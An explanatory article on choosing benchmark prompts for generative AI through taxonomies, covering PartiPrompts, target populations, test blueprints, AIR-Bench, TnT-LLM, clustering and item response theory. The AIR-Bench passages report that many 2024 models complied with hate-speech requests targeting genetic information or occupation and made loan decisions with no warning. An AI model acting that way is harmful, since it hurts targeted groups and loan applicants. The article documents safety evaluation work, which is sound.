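# Taxonomy-based prompt sampling for generative benchmarks

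## Prompt sets, taxonomies and cells

Taxonomy-based prompt sampling is a method for choosing the prompts in a benchmark for generative AI, which is AI that produces open-ended output such as text or pictures. The designer sorts possible prompts into named categories and then picks prompts from each.

To run a benchmark, an evaluator gives a system a fixed list of inputs, called the prompt set. A rule or a judge turns each output into a number, and the evaluator averages the numbers. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the rule is exact match, which means the system's answer must equal the stored answer. Pictures and essays have no stored answer, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to score them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a model as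 judge and 13.0% used human ratings, with some using several methods.

Much of the appeal of automated benchmarks is practical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

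### Why the choice of prompts matters

An image generator accepts any text, and there is no equivalent of a school syllabus that lists everything it should be able to draw. The benchmark's designer therefore decides what to test, and that decision directly affects the score.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a set has n prompts, of which nₖ belong to kind k, and the system's average score on kind k is mₖ. The plain average over all prompts is then

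S = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · mₖ

which is a weighted average, with weights that the designer fixed by deciding how many prompts of each kind to include. Take an invented system that succeeds on 90% of simple prompts and 50% of hard ones. It scores 82% on a set that is four-fifths simple and 70% on an even split.

Changing the prompts can also change which of two systems wins. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced an image generator called Parti and compared it with a program that returns the training image closest to the prompt. Five people judged each pair of images. On 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, the majority found the retrieved image more realistic in 54.8% of cases. On PartiPrompts, a new set that the researchers built to include much stranger requests, the majority found Parti's image more realistic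 in 63.2% of cases. The share of prompts on which Parti's image matched the prompt better also rose, from 55.2% on MS-COCO to 75.9% on PartiPrompts.

The change in matching is easy to explain, since a large image collection probably contains a bowl of broccoli and apples but not a toaster shaking hands with a microwave. The reversal on realism is odder, because the retrieved images are real. Perhaps judges marked down the realism of pictures that had little to do with the request. Someone who had seen only the MS-COCO result would have formed a different view of the two systems.

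### Sorting the prompts: PartiPrompts

A taxonomy is a scheme for sorting prompts into named categories. Each property it sorts them by is an axis, and a cell is a combination of one value from each axis.

PartiPrompts, a set of just over 1,600 English prompts, is a convenient example because it has only two axes. The first, "category", is the broad group a prompt belongs to. It has 12 values: Abstract, Animals, Artifacts, Arts, Food & Beverage, Illustrations, Indoor Scenes, Outdoor Scenes, People, Produce & Plants, Vehicles and World Knowledge. The second, "challenge", is what makes the prompt hard to draw. Its 11 values include Basic, Simple Detail, Quantity, Perspective, Imagination and Writing & Symbols.

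The prompt "a horse without a rider" falls under Animals on the first axis, since the main participant is an animal, and under Linguistic Structures on the second. The difficulty there is the word "without". A generator that picks up "horse" and "rider" but misses the negation will draw a rider. Here are some of the neighbouring cells, with one real prompt from each:

| | Basic | Linguistic Structures | Perspective |
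|---|---|---|---|
| **Animals** | a corgi | a horse without a rider | the eyes of an owl |
| **Vehicles** | a boat | a rowboat without paddles | an overhead view of a pickup truck with boxes in its flatbed |
| **Produce & Plants** | a walnut | a banana without its peel | a cross-section view of a walnut |

Crossing two axes doesn't guarantee that every cell will have many prompts. Twelve categories and 11 challenges make 132 possible cells. An even spread would put about 12 prompts in each, but the actual spread is uneven. Nearly all of the 46 prompts in the Abstract category, for example, are single words, short phrases or numbers, such as "hope" and "42", that fall under the Basic challenge.

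Many prompts could fit more than one cell. To keep the analysis manageable, the designers gave every prompt a single primary label on each axis, using tie-breaking rules. A prompt with a proper noun tends to go to World Knowledge, so a painting of a street in Paris goes there rather than in Arts. Categories with few prompts get preference over fuller ones, so a raccoon painted in the style of Van Gogh goes in Arts rather than Animals. People takes priority over every other category, so a team playing baseball at the beach counts as People. The designers wanted later researchers on fairness and bias to be able to separate out every prompt that involves people. These rules are sensible, but they affect what a category score means. The Outdoor Scenes score, for instance, excludes outdoor scenes with people in them.

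By contrast, DrawBench, a set of 200 image prompts from the same period, has a single list of 11 labels. Some name a group of prompts ("DALL-E", after an earlier image generator) and others name a difficulty ("Counting"). Such a list can't show whether a system counts animals better than it counts vehicles. Two separate axes make that comparison possible, although it may rest on a handful of prompts.

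Breaking a result down by category and challenge can reveal differences that the overall average doesn't show. The Parti researchers compared two versions of their model, one with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 3 billion. Overall, judges found that the larger model's image matched the prompt better in 62.7% of cases. By category, the larger model was well ahead on Abstract and World Knowledge and level with the smaller one on Produce & Plants. By challenge, it produced the more realistic image on everything except Basic prompts, where the extra size didn't help and may have hurt slightly.

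### The target population

A score on 1,600 prompts is of little interest unless readers can use it to infer something about prompts outside the set. The target population is the collection of prompts to which the score is meant to generalize.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose one template for every evaluation: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. In their example, the makers of a conversational search engine want to know how often it stereotypes people in typical use. The makers already have prompts from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. A rate computed on those prompts would vastly overestimate how often ordinary users meet the problem, because the prompts come from the wrong population. The makers can still use them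 to find out whether the system can stereotype people at all.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, bases the choice of population on the reason for measuring, and the choice of sampling design (random, stratified or hand-picked) on the population.

NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark reports often don't make this distinction, and it can change their conclusions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result. In its analysis of 22 language models, NIST noted that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without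 differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Wider error bars account only for chance in which questions were drawn, and they assume that the questions are something like a random sample from the population. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds a requirement from psychological testing that the designer also give a theoretical reason why these items, scored in this way, represent the ability in question. The population for PartiPrompts is most naturally read as "prompts that test the limits of image generators", since that is what its designers set out to write. Its average score is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary users' requests that a system handles well.

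### Where prompts come from and how designers choose them

Of the four main sources of prompts, writing by people with relevant knowledge gives designers the most control and takes the most labour. Most of PartiPrompts was written this way, with only about 7% taken from earlier papers. Designers can also reuse older datasets and exams, but they then inherit choices made for other reasons. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

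User logs are a third source, and the most direct one when the population is typical use. The evaluator takes a random sample of the prompts the system received over some period. But logs only record what current users ask of a current system, and people probably stop asking for things it does badly. Finally, a language model can generate prompts cheaply and in any quantity, but they may cluster around whatever that model produces most readily.

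Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included newly handcrafted items, 42.6% reused existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model. Only a third relied on a single source.

The review is the best available picture of how designers then pick from these sources, so its method matters. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the earliest from 2018 and the latest from 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers went through those by hand and kept 445. They then recorded how each benchmark's authors had selected their items:

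- *Targeted* sampling means defining a space of tasks and deliberately choosing items within it, for example compiling news reports that disagree with each other to test whether a model can synthesise them. 55.2% of benchmarks used it at least in part.
- *Criterion* sampling means taking everything in a larger collection that passes a stated rule, such as filtering recent machine-learning papers to make literature-search questions. 46.2% used it.
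- *Random* sampling means defining the space and letting chance choose. 17.1% used it, and 7.0% used nothing else.

The shares add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix methods. A further 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, which takes whatever data is readily available.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their answers on sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average, the second-lowest figure among 30 questions. The 17.1% is also somewhat ambiguous, because elsewhere in the paper it covers "random or stratified" sampling, where stratified means dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number from each. The broad ordering still seems believable, with deliberate choice common and chance selection rare.

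Filling the cells of a taxonomy by hand is targeted sampling. It ensures that certain kinds of prompt are present, but it gives no statistical grounds for treating the prompts in a cell as typical of that cell. Stratified sampling would provide those grounds, but it requires a large pool of prompts from the target population, which most designers of generative benchmarks lack.

### The test blueprint

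Teachers have long handled a version of this problem with a test blueprint, or table of specifications, which lists content against type of thinking and sets the number of questions for each cell. The types of thinking usually come from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1950s scheme of six levels from recall up to skills such as analysis and evaluation.

Fives and DiDonato-Barnes (2013), in *Classroom Test Construction*, work through a history unit for ten-year-olds with 12 learning objectives, 150 minutes of teaching and a ten-question test. They collapse Bloom's six levels into lower and higher, partly because teachers have limited time and the finer levels are hard to tell apart. Each objective earns questions in proportion to the minutes spent on it:

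| Objective | Minutes | Questions earned | Questions set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the groups who settled the Middle Colonies | 15 | 1.00 | 1, lower level |
| Evaluate the impact of the Great Awakening sermons | 20 | 1.33 | 1, higher level |
| Analyse the importance of the Great Wagon Road | 10 | 0.67 | 1, higher level |
| Identify Benjamin Franklin's contributions to Philadelphia | 5 | 0.33 | none |

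The finished test has five lower-level and five higher-level questions. Rounding left two of the 12 objectives untested, which the authors accept because a test can only sample what a student knows.

Blueprints remain in everyday use. For *Ears for examinations*, a 2026 study of AI-generated revision podcasts for medical students, the researchers wrote 60 questions on six topics, with four recall, three application and three analysis questions on each. Blueprints are usually used to avoid construct under-representation, where a test neglects part of what it is meant to measure. However, *Analysis of Physiology Theory Question Papers for Competency-Based Medical Education Implementation* (2024) cites earlier reviews of exam papers, which found that examiners in some specialties did not consistently follow the blueprints they had.

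*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats an AI benchmark as an educational test, whose scores are meaningful only insofar as its tasks represent the intended domain. The parallel is close, but it is weakest at the column of class minutes. A teacher can look up how long the class spent on Benjamin Franklin, whereas the designer of an open-ended benchmark has to decide what the rows and columns are and then find some other reason for giving a cell ten prompts instead of two.

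## Domain: sorting prompts by subject and task

The rows are often domains. A domain combines a prompt's subject with the kind of task it sets, such as "medicine, explaining a diagnosis" or "kitchenware, making an advert".

People often use the word loosely, for any of three things:

- *Topic* is the subject matter, such as law or animals.
- *Task* is what the user wants done, such as explaining, selling or translating.
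- *Form* is the kind of output that comes back, such as a letter, a poem or a 3D render.

The prompt "Make a poster that teaches five-year-olds to wash their hands" has hygiene as its topic, teaching as its task and a poster as its form. Domain covers only topic and task. Form should have its own field because a user can change it without changing the topic or task.

Published lists of image-prompt categories use different sorting criteria. *ELIQ* (2026), a method for assessing the quality of AI-generated images, sorts by subject matter: Indoor Scenes, Urban Scenes, Natural Scenes, People & Activities, Objects & Artifacts, Food, and Events. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues at Google sorted 2.1 million conversations with Gemini's image models by purpose, into social sharing, marketing, education, product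 display and architecture. Arena, which ranks image generators by users' votes, mixes several kinds of category. "Portraits" is a topic, "Product, Branding & Commercial Design" is a purpose, "3D Imaging & Modeling" is closer to a form, and "Text Rendering" is a skill.

There is some evidence that topic and task are different things to label. In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) made two lists of labels for the same conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, one of 25 topics and one of 10 user intents. Three people labelled each of 400 conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.624 for the main topic and 0.553 for the main intent. Agreement was lower for intent even though its list was shorter. The researchers suggest that this is because the topic is usually explicit in the text, while the intent has to be inferred.

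### Working from documents: AIR-Bench 2024

In a top-down taxonomy, the designer fixes the categories before looking at any prompts. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for safety testing. Its categories come from a companion study whose researchers extracted every risk named in 8 government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from 9 AI companies.

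The researchers arranged the risks in four tiers of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from broadest to narrowest. "Automated Decision-Making", for example, is one of the 45 and includes the narrow category "Financing eligibility/Creditworthiness". A prompt in that narrow category contains a fictional bank client's credit score, income and debts, along with an instruction to decide whether he gets a $50,000 loan.

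Language models drafted the prompts and human experts revised them, typically over two or three rounds, until each category had five to ten. That produced 1,873 base prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote them in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority ("According to numerous cybersecurity experts..."), which brought the total to 5,694.

Working from documents catches risks that researchers hadn't thought to test. Zeng and colleagues mapped three earlier safety benchmarks onto their 45 mid-level categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, although it appears in the regulations of all three jurisdictions. The omission mattered because most of the 22 models in the 2024 tests made the financial decision they were asked for, with no warning against relying on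 it.

The list also lets a reader separate out the results relevant to one law. Two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused 89% of all the prompts, the highest rate in the test. The Claude 3 family refused only around 71% of prompts in the 11 categories that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable.

The coverage comparison is a little circular, because a benchmark built from these 45 categories will cover all of them. A list like this also omits any harm that no regulator or company has written down, and the source documents change. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI removed military and warfare from the prohibited uses in its usage policy. A designer who read only the newer policy would have no such category, though the requests were no safer than before. Zeng and colleagues accept that their list will need regular updates.

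The documents don't show how often people make each kind of request. They also deal only with harm, and the benchmark counts only refusals, so it can't measure how well a model handles ordinary legal or financial work.

A top-down taxonomy can start from users' needs instead of laws. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on what someone would need from an image caption if they couldn't see the image. GPT-5 drafted categories for four settings (natural photographs, documents, online shopping and robotics), and human experts merged and pruned them to 25 broad categories and 69 narrow ones. Each setting has its own list because shopping and robotics, for example, require different information about the same cup.

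### Working from prompts: clustering

A bottom-up taxonomy starts with a pile of real prompts and looks for groups in it. The older way of doing this is clustering, which takes four steps:

1. A model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. An algorithm groups the prompts whose numbers lie close together.
3. A person or a language model reads a sample from each group and gives it a name and a description.
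4. The designer merges groups that overlap too much and decides how many to keep.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes two earlier studies that clustered prompts from users of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in roughly this way.

Arena also used clustering to analyse over 4 million prompts from visitors to its Text-to-Image Arena, and in 2026 it announced seven categories. "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery" is the largest, with about 43% of prompts, and 3D work accounts for about 10%. The remaining five are commercial design, cartoon and fantasy, art, portraits and text rendering. A prompt can belong to several categories.

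Arena now publishes a ranking for each category, and the order of the models differs between categories. On the leaderboard of 28 January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. GPT-image-1.5 generally came first overall, while Nano-banana-pro did better on 3D work. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because each category ranking uses fewer votes than the overall one. Still, the portrait ranking is the better guide for someone choosing a model for portraits.

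Clustering groups prompts by what they mention, which is a known weakness. Wan and colleagues tried it on their Copilot conversations and got accurate topic labels but poor intent labels. This makes sense because a request to explain a tenancy agreement and a request to write one share most of their words.

### Working from prompts: a language model that revises a list

Wan and colleagues developed TnT-LLM to address that weakness. It has a language model read the conversations and write the categories itself, revising them as it goes. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) later applied this procedure to study what people do when they upload images to Microsoft Copilot, drawing on 42,617 such sessions from August and September 2024.

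1. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, summarised what the user wanted in each session and what the assistant had to do with the image, in at most 50 words each.
2. The researchers drew 10,000 sessions at random and split them into 50 batches of 200.
3. The model received a draft list of categories along with the first batch. It scored the list from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted, explained the score, suggested changes and rewrote the list, with a limit of ten categories.
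4. The revised list went back in with the next batch, and so on through all 50.
5. The model then gave every session a primary category and, where one applied, a secondary one. It could also answer "Undefined".

The final list has ten categories: Recognition, Knowledge, OCR & Text Extraction (reading text in images), Spatial Awareness, Language & Text Generation, Reasoning, Code Generation, Data Analysis, Document Processing, and Image Generation & Editing.

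The procedure is only partly bottom-up, because the first draft of the list held six categories adapted from an earlier benchmark, and all six remained in the final ten. The procedure also gives somewhat different lists on different runs. Ye and colleagues repeated it six times on the Copilot data, three times with a limit of ten categories and three with a limit of 20. Document Processing, or something equivalent, appeared in only two of the six runs, and one run had a separate category for translation. Two researchers merged the variants by hand. The paper describes the runs as converging on the same ten categories, which seems to overstate how closely they agreed.

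*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test. It used the material behind eight taxonomies that software-engineering researchers had made by hand, and compared those taxonomies with ones generated by TnT-LLM and by CLIMB, a newer method that clusters first. Model judges scored the results from 1 to 5 on up to 12 criteria. TnT-LLM's taxonomies scored as well as the human ones, while CLIMB's averaged almost a full point lower. CLIMB did nearly as well as the humans when the category names matched words in the text, but worse when the categories depended on inferring a hidden cause. It was also 8 to 49 times cheaper, so it may be the better choice for a plain list of topics.

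### How fine the categories should be

Broad categories can conceal large differences. Ye and colleagues' list includes counting objects under Recognition, but even a separate "counting" category might be too broad. Suppose an image generator gets the number right on 90% of prompts that ask for up to three objects and on 20% of prompts that ask for more. If four-fifths of the counting prompts ask for three or fewer, the category score is 76%, which makes the generator look reasonably good at counting even though it usually gets the number wrong when asked for more than three objects.

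On AIR-Bench, models from 2024 refused hate-speech requests overall more consistently than almost any other kind of request. Within that category, they mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when the hate speech targeted people's genetic information or occupation.

Arena's "Product, Branding & Commercial Design" may have a similar problem because it combines logos with product photographs, which Tucker-Ray and colleagues separate. In their data, requests for exact wording were most common in marketing material, while the vast majority of product-image conversations didn't mention text. A model that renders lighting beautifully but misspells words could get a middling score in Arena's combined category, even though it would suit a shop that only needs pictures of shoes.

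Finer categories also have drawbacks. AIR-Bench has 314 categories with about 18 prompts each, but most of those are rewordings, so each category has only about six distinct requests. Labellers also find narrow categories harder to apply. TnT-LLM produced more than three times as many categories as a four-layer taxonomy made by human experts. When Nakashima and colleagues had several models label items with the generated lists, agreement (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.469 at the top layer to 0.372 at the bottom.

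A reasonable rule is to split a category when its parts give different results and the difference would matter to someone, and to stop when labellers can no longer tell the parts apart.

### One label, several, or none

PartiPrompts gives every prompt a single category, which keeps the arithmetic simple but loses a lot of information when most prompts fit more than one. Ye and colleagues found that 74% of image-upload sessions involved more than one capability.

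Allowing several labels fixes that but makes labelling less reliable. In Wan and colleagues' study, agreement between human annotators on topic fell from 0.624 for the main label to 0.467 for the full set of labels. Agreement between GPT-4 and the human annotators fell from 0.695 to 0.102. Matching a full set exactly is a strict test, but agreement with GPT-4 fell because it attached every label that could apply, while the humans were more selective. A designer who switches from human to model labelling could therefore see categories grow without any change in the prompts.

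Overlapping labels also make category scores harder to compare. Arena reports that the model Flux-2-dev excels in commercial design, art and text rendering. Commercial prompts often ask for text, so the results for commercial design and text rendering may partly count the same success twice. The overlap isn't complete, since Arena's sample prompt for commercial design describes an album cover and specifies no text.

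Some prompts fit no category. Wan and colleagues gave their labelling model an "Other" option and used the share of conversations given that label to measure how much their list missed. The share was under 0.5%, though vague categories also keep this figure low. Ye and colleagues' "Knowledge" category, which covers applying factual, commonsense and contextual information, could include almost any prompt. Many clustering methods leave no prompts ungrouped because they assign each one to the nearest group.

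Nakashima and colleagues treat "Other" as an ordinary category because real data contains junk that needs a category. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that were unclear or matched none of their categories. Arena makes tagging optional and separately filters out prompts it considers too noisy to judge. Keeping "Other" and reading through it from time to time seems the best option, because a new kind of request will probably show up there first.

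### Three awkward prompts

Separating topic, task and form helps most with prompts that seem to belong in two places.

| Prompt | Topic | Task | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter in rhyming couplets demanding that a landlord return a deposit | housing law | persuade | letter in verse |
| An advert for a coffee grinder with "HALF PRICE UNTIL SUNDAY" in large letters | kitchenware | sell | poster with fixed wording |
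| A scene in which a doctor tells a character which painkillers are safe with her blood thinner | medicine | tell a story, or get advice | dialogue |

If a list of domains contains both "law" and "creative writing", a legal letter in verse could go under either, and the choice affects the score. A judge who treats it as creative writing will check the rhymes and may well pass a letter that gets the legal deadline wrong. If verse is recorded as the form, the letter can stay under law and the judge can check both the rhymes and the deadline.

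In the three image taxonomies, the advert would go under Objects & Artifacts (*ELIQ*), marketing (Tucker-Ray and colleagues), and both commercial design and text rendering (Arena). Legible lettering is a requirement for the picture, often the hardest one to meet, rather than a subject or purpose. PartiPrompts handles this well by putting "Writing & Symbols" on its challenge axis. Tucker-Ray and colleagues do something similar by asking separately whether the user gave exact words, a lettering style, both or neither.

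The medical prompt is harder to label because its task is unclear. The user might be a novelist or a patient, and two careful labellers could disagree without either being wrong. The topic is still medicine, since the drug information needs to be right in both cases. The designer can label the prompt as medicine, record the fictional dialogue as its form and mark the task as uncertain. Labelling it only as fiction would remove it from the medical results, where a safety tester would want it.

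### Whether categories taken from usage are neutral

Bottom-up categories are appealing because they seem to come from what people do rather than from a committee's decision about what matters. Ye and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks for models that read images reflect the history of the research field more than the behaviour of users, and they support this by comparing Copilot use with 253 published benchmarks. Their own procedure also gives the argument some support. It added four categories to the original six, including writing code and processing documents, which people evidently wanted but the earlier benchmark had not singled out.

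Usage data is not entirely neutral, because it depends on who the users are. Ye and colleagues' Copilot sample excludes business and school accounts, so it probably misses much office work. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that usage also differs between countries. Requests to change someone's clothing appeared in 35.2% of image conversations from Bangladesh and 22.8% of those from Vietnam, the country with the tenth-highest share. Arena's visitors choose to spend time comparing image generators, and they may care more about camera lenses than most people do.

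Usage also depends on what models could do at the time. Google's Nano Banana models, released from late 2025, could keep a person's face consistent across images, and people began making pictures of themselves hugging their younger selves. Tucker-Ray and colleagues think this use is probably new, though in general they can't tell new uses from old ones that have just become easier. A taxonomy built from logs a year earlier would probably have left it out. Ye and colleagues likewise warn that their sessions date from soon after Copilot became able to read images.

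Perhaps the most serious problem is that the categories depend on choices made by the people sorting the logs. Wan and colleagues got 25 topics or 10 intents from the same conversations, depending on what they asked the model for. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends already known from the press, social media or blog posts, which would have excluded a private hobby that never drew public attention. Using a language model to write the categories introduces further choices. Shah, White and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, point out that nobody outside the process has validated such a list, and that using the same kind of model to create and apply it risks a feedback loop. They recommend having human experts check it.

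So a usage-based list is good evidence of what certain people asked certain models for during a certain period. That is close to what a designer needs to represent typical use of a similar product. It is much less suitable for rare but serious requests, which may be too few to form a cluster. A list drawn from regulations or expert knowledge covers those better. Some designers combine the two kinds of list. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) merged categories that TnT-LLM had found in public ChatGPT conversations with others that product managers had chosen, so that the list would also fit the work Microsoft's workplace assistant was meant for.

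## Difficulty: hard for whom, and measured how

Prompts in the same domain can differ greatly in difficulty. "A corgi" and "nine corgis, each with a different name on its collar" are both prompts for animal pictures, but a generator that gets the first right may well get the second wrong.

Difficulty is how likely a stated group of models or people is to fail a prompt. Designers who label prompts "easy" or "hard" usually rely on one of four things:

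- *Model failure*: how often a particular set of models fails the prompt.
- *Human failure or time*: how often people fail it, or how long a competent person needs.
- *Demands*: how much the prompt requires of each ability on a fixed list, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry.
- *Declared level*: the label that the prompt's author gave it.

Failure rates and times are measurements, while demands and declared levels are closer to predictions. Designers need predictions because they have to choose prompts before there are any results. Those predictions can be wrong, and even the measurements can conflict.

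### Where the definitions disagree

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) includes a prompt that shows a neon sign with letters in several colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies get it wrong, so it is fairly hard if difficulty is measured by model failure. People find it easy. Its demands are probably low, since it takes careful looking but almost no knowledge or reasoning. The paper also presents it as elementary. A designer collecting hard prompts would keep it if difficulty meant model failure, but reject it under the other three definitions.

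In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of up to 100 items and no outside tools. On lists of 80, one model had to write more text to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. Computer scientists consider subset sum far harder because no known method solves every large case quickly. But sorting requires a long output in which a single error makes the answer wrong, while a model can often find a subset by trying a few likely candidates.

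People and models can also find different things hard. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about a scene after something in it has moved. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell about half as much, from 94.2% to 85.6%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, difficulty labels based on the human results would probably exaggerate how much harder the threshold questions are for that model.

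Guessing can also make measured accuracy contradict the declared difficulty levels. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) gives models that can read images a series of questions about an image. The fifth question adds a "what if" to the fourth, and the designers meant it to be harder, but it has fewer plausible answers. Always giving the most common answer, without seeing the image, would score 41.4% on the fifth question and 27.5% on the fourth. Every model's raw accuracy rose from the fourth to the fifth, and the intended order reappeared only after the researchers corrected for guessing. Difficulty labels on machine-written prompts also need checking, since a language model told to write a hard prompt may fail to do so.

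### Item response theory

Raw failure rates depend on which models took the test. A prompt that 30% of strong models fail is harder than one that 30% of weak models fail, but the two rates look identical. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the prompts and the ability of the models together. Its two-parameter form is

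P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where

- P is the probability that the model succeeds on the prompt;
- θ (theta) is the model's ability;
- b is the prompt's difficulty, on the same scale as θ;
- a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty;
- exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

When a model's ability equals the difficulty b, the exponent is zero and P is one half. With a = 1, a model one unit above b succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above succeeds 95% of the time.

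An evaluator learns most from a prompt whose outcome is in doubt. The theory measures this as information, which is how much one result helps to pin down θ:

I = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1 and a prompt matched to the model's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the prompt is three units too easy, P is 0.953 and the information is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Five or six of these easy prompts would provide as much information as one matched prompt. A prompt three units too hard is just as uninformative, because the model's failure is equally predictable.

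This might suggest pitching every prompt at the same well-chosen level. The trouble is that a benchmark has to measure models of different abilities. Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate (its typical error) is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose a designer has 90 prompts with a = 1, and either sets them all at difficulty 0 or puts 30 each at −3, 0 and 3. The standard errors are:

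| Model's ability | All 90 at difficulty 0 | 30 each at −3, 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The concentrated set is better for the middle model and much worse for the other two. The spread set measures all three about equally well and will still be somewhat useful when stronger models arrive. Spread matters even more when prompts discriminate sharply. With a = 2, a matched prompt carries information of 1, but a prompt three units away carries only about 0.01. A concentrated set makes sense if the only goal is to separate a few models that the designer already knows are similar.

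*BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models on 100 commonsense questions. All eight solved ten of the questions on every run, and none ever solved three others. Those 13 questions did nothing to rank the models, and the results show only that their difficulty lies well below or well above the models' abilities. One category contained both kinds of question, so a designer can't get a spread of difficulty just by including many categories.

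### When judges pick a favourite

The formula assumes that each output passes or fails. Many benchmarks for pictures and writing instead show a judge two outputs and ask which is better, as Arena does with its voters. What an evaluator can model then is the chance that system A's output beats system B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ_A − θ_B)))

The prompt's difficulty, b, cancels out. If a prompt makes both outputs worse by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the judge's choice, so we can't tell from the votes on a prompt whether it is hard, however many we collect.

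We can still estimate a from the votes, but it now measures how well the prompt brings out a difference between the systems. If A is one unit better than B, it wins 73% of votes on a prompt with a = 1 and only 52.5% on a prompt with a = 0.1. A prompt can have a low value of a because it is so easy that both systems do it perfectly, or so hard that both do it badly. Voters can also disagree about which output is better, as they might for "a beautiful living room". Easiness may be why the larger Parti model had no advantage in realism on Basic prompts such as "a corgi".

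Designers who collect preferences therefore still need a spread of difficulty, but they need another source for their difficulty labels. The simplest fix is to ask the judge a second question, such as whether each output does what the prompt asked. Allowing "both good" and "both bad" as answers would also help. If judges give marks out of 100, designers can define difficulty as 100 minus a stated group's average mark. They could also set a pass mark and use the original formula, though each prompt's difficulty would then depend on the pass mark.

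### Rating the task instead of the results

Item response theory still needs results from models, and its estimates depend on which models and prompts are included. The research group Epoch AI uses it to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. The ADeLe Team, which favours a different approach, objects that this scale is unstable because the models and benchmarks behind it change every few months. I think evaluators can partly fix this by holding the values of some old prompts constant as anchors, but these prompts stop helping once every new model passes them.

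Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use a system called ADeLe to rate what each task requires on 18 scales from 0 to 5+. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

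The levels measure difficulty for people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a task at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 prompts from 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings' agreement with a consensus among five of the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 generally counts as good.

The ratings help explain why a prompt is hard, which a failure rate can't do. One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad maths problems and 59.1% on GPQA, the science questions mentioned earlier. The two sets are about equally hard for it by failure rate. According to the ratings, GPQA requires less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge.

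ADeLe defines a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the paper's preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show why this is steadier than an average score. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of a group of natural-science prompts right, which put its ability at 4.3. If a designer added many copies of the group's 699 hardest prompts, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

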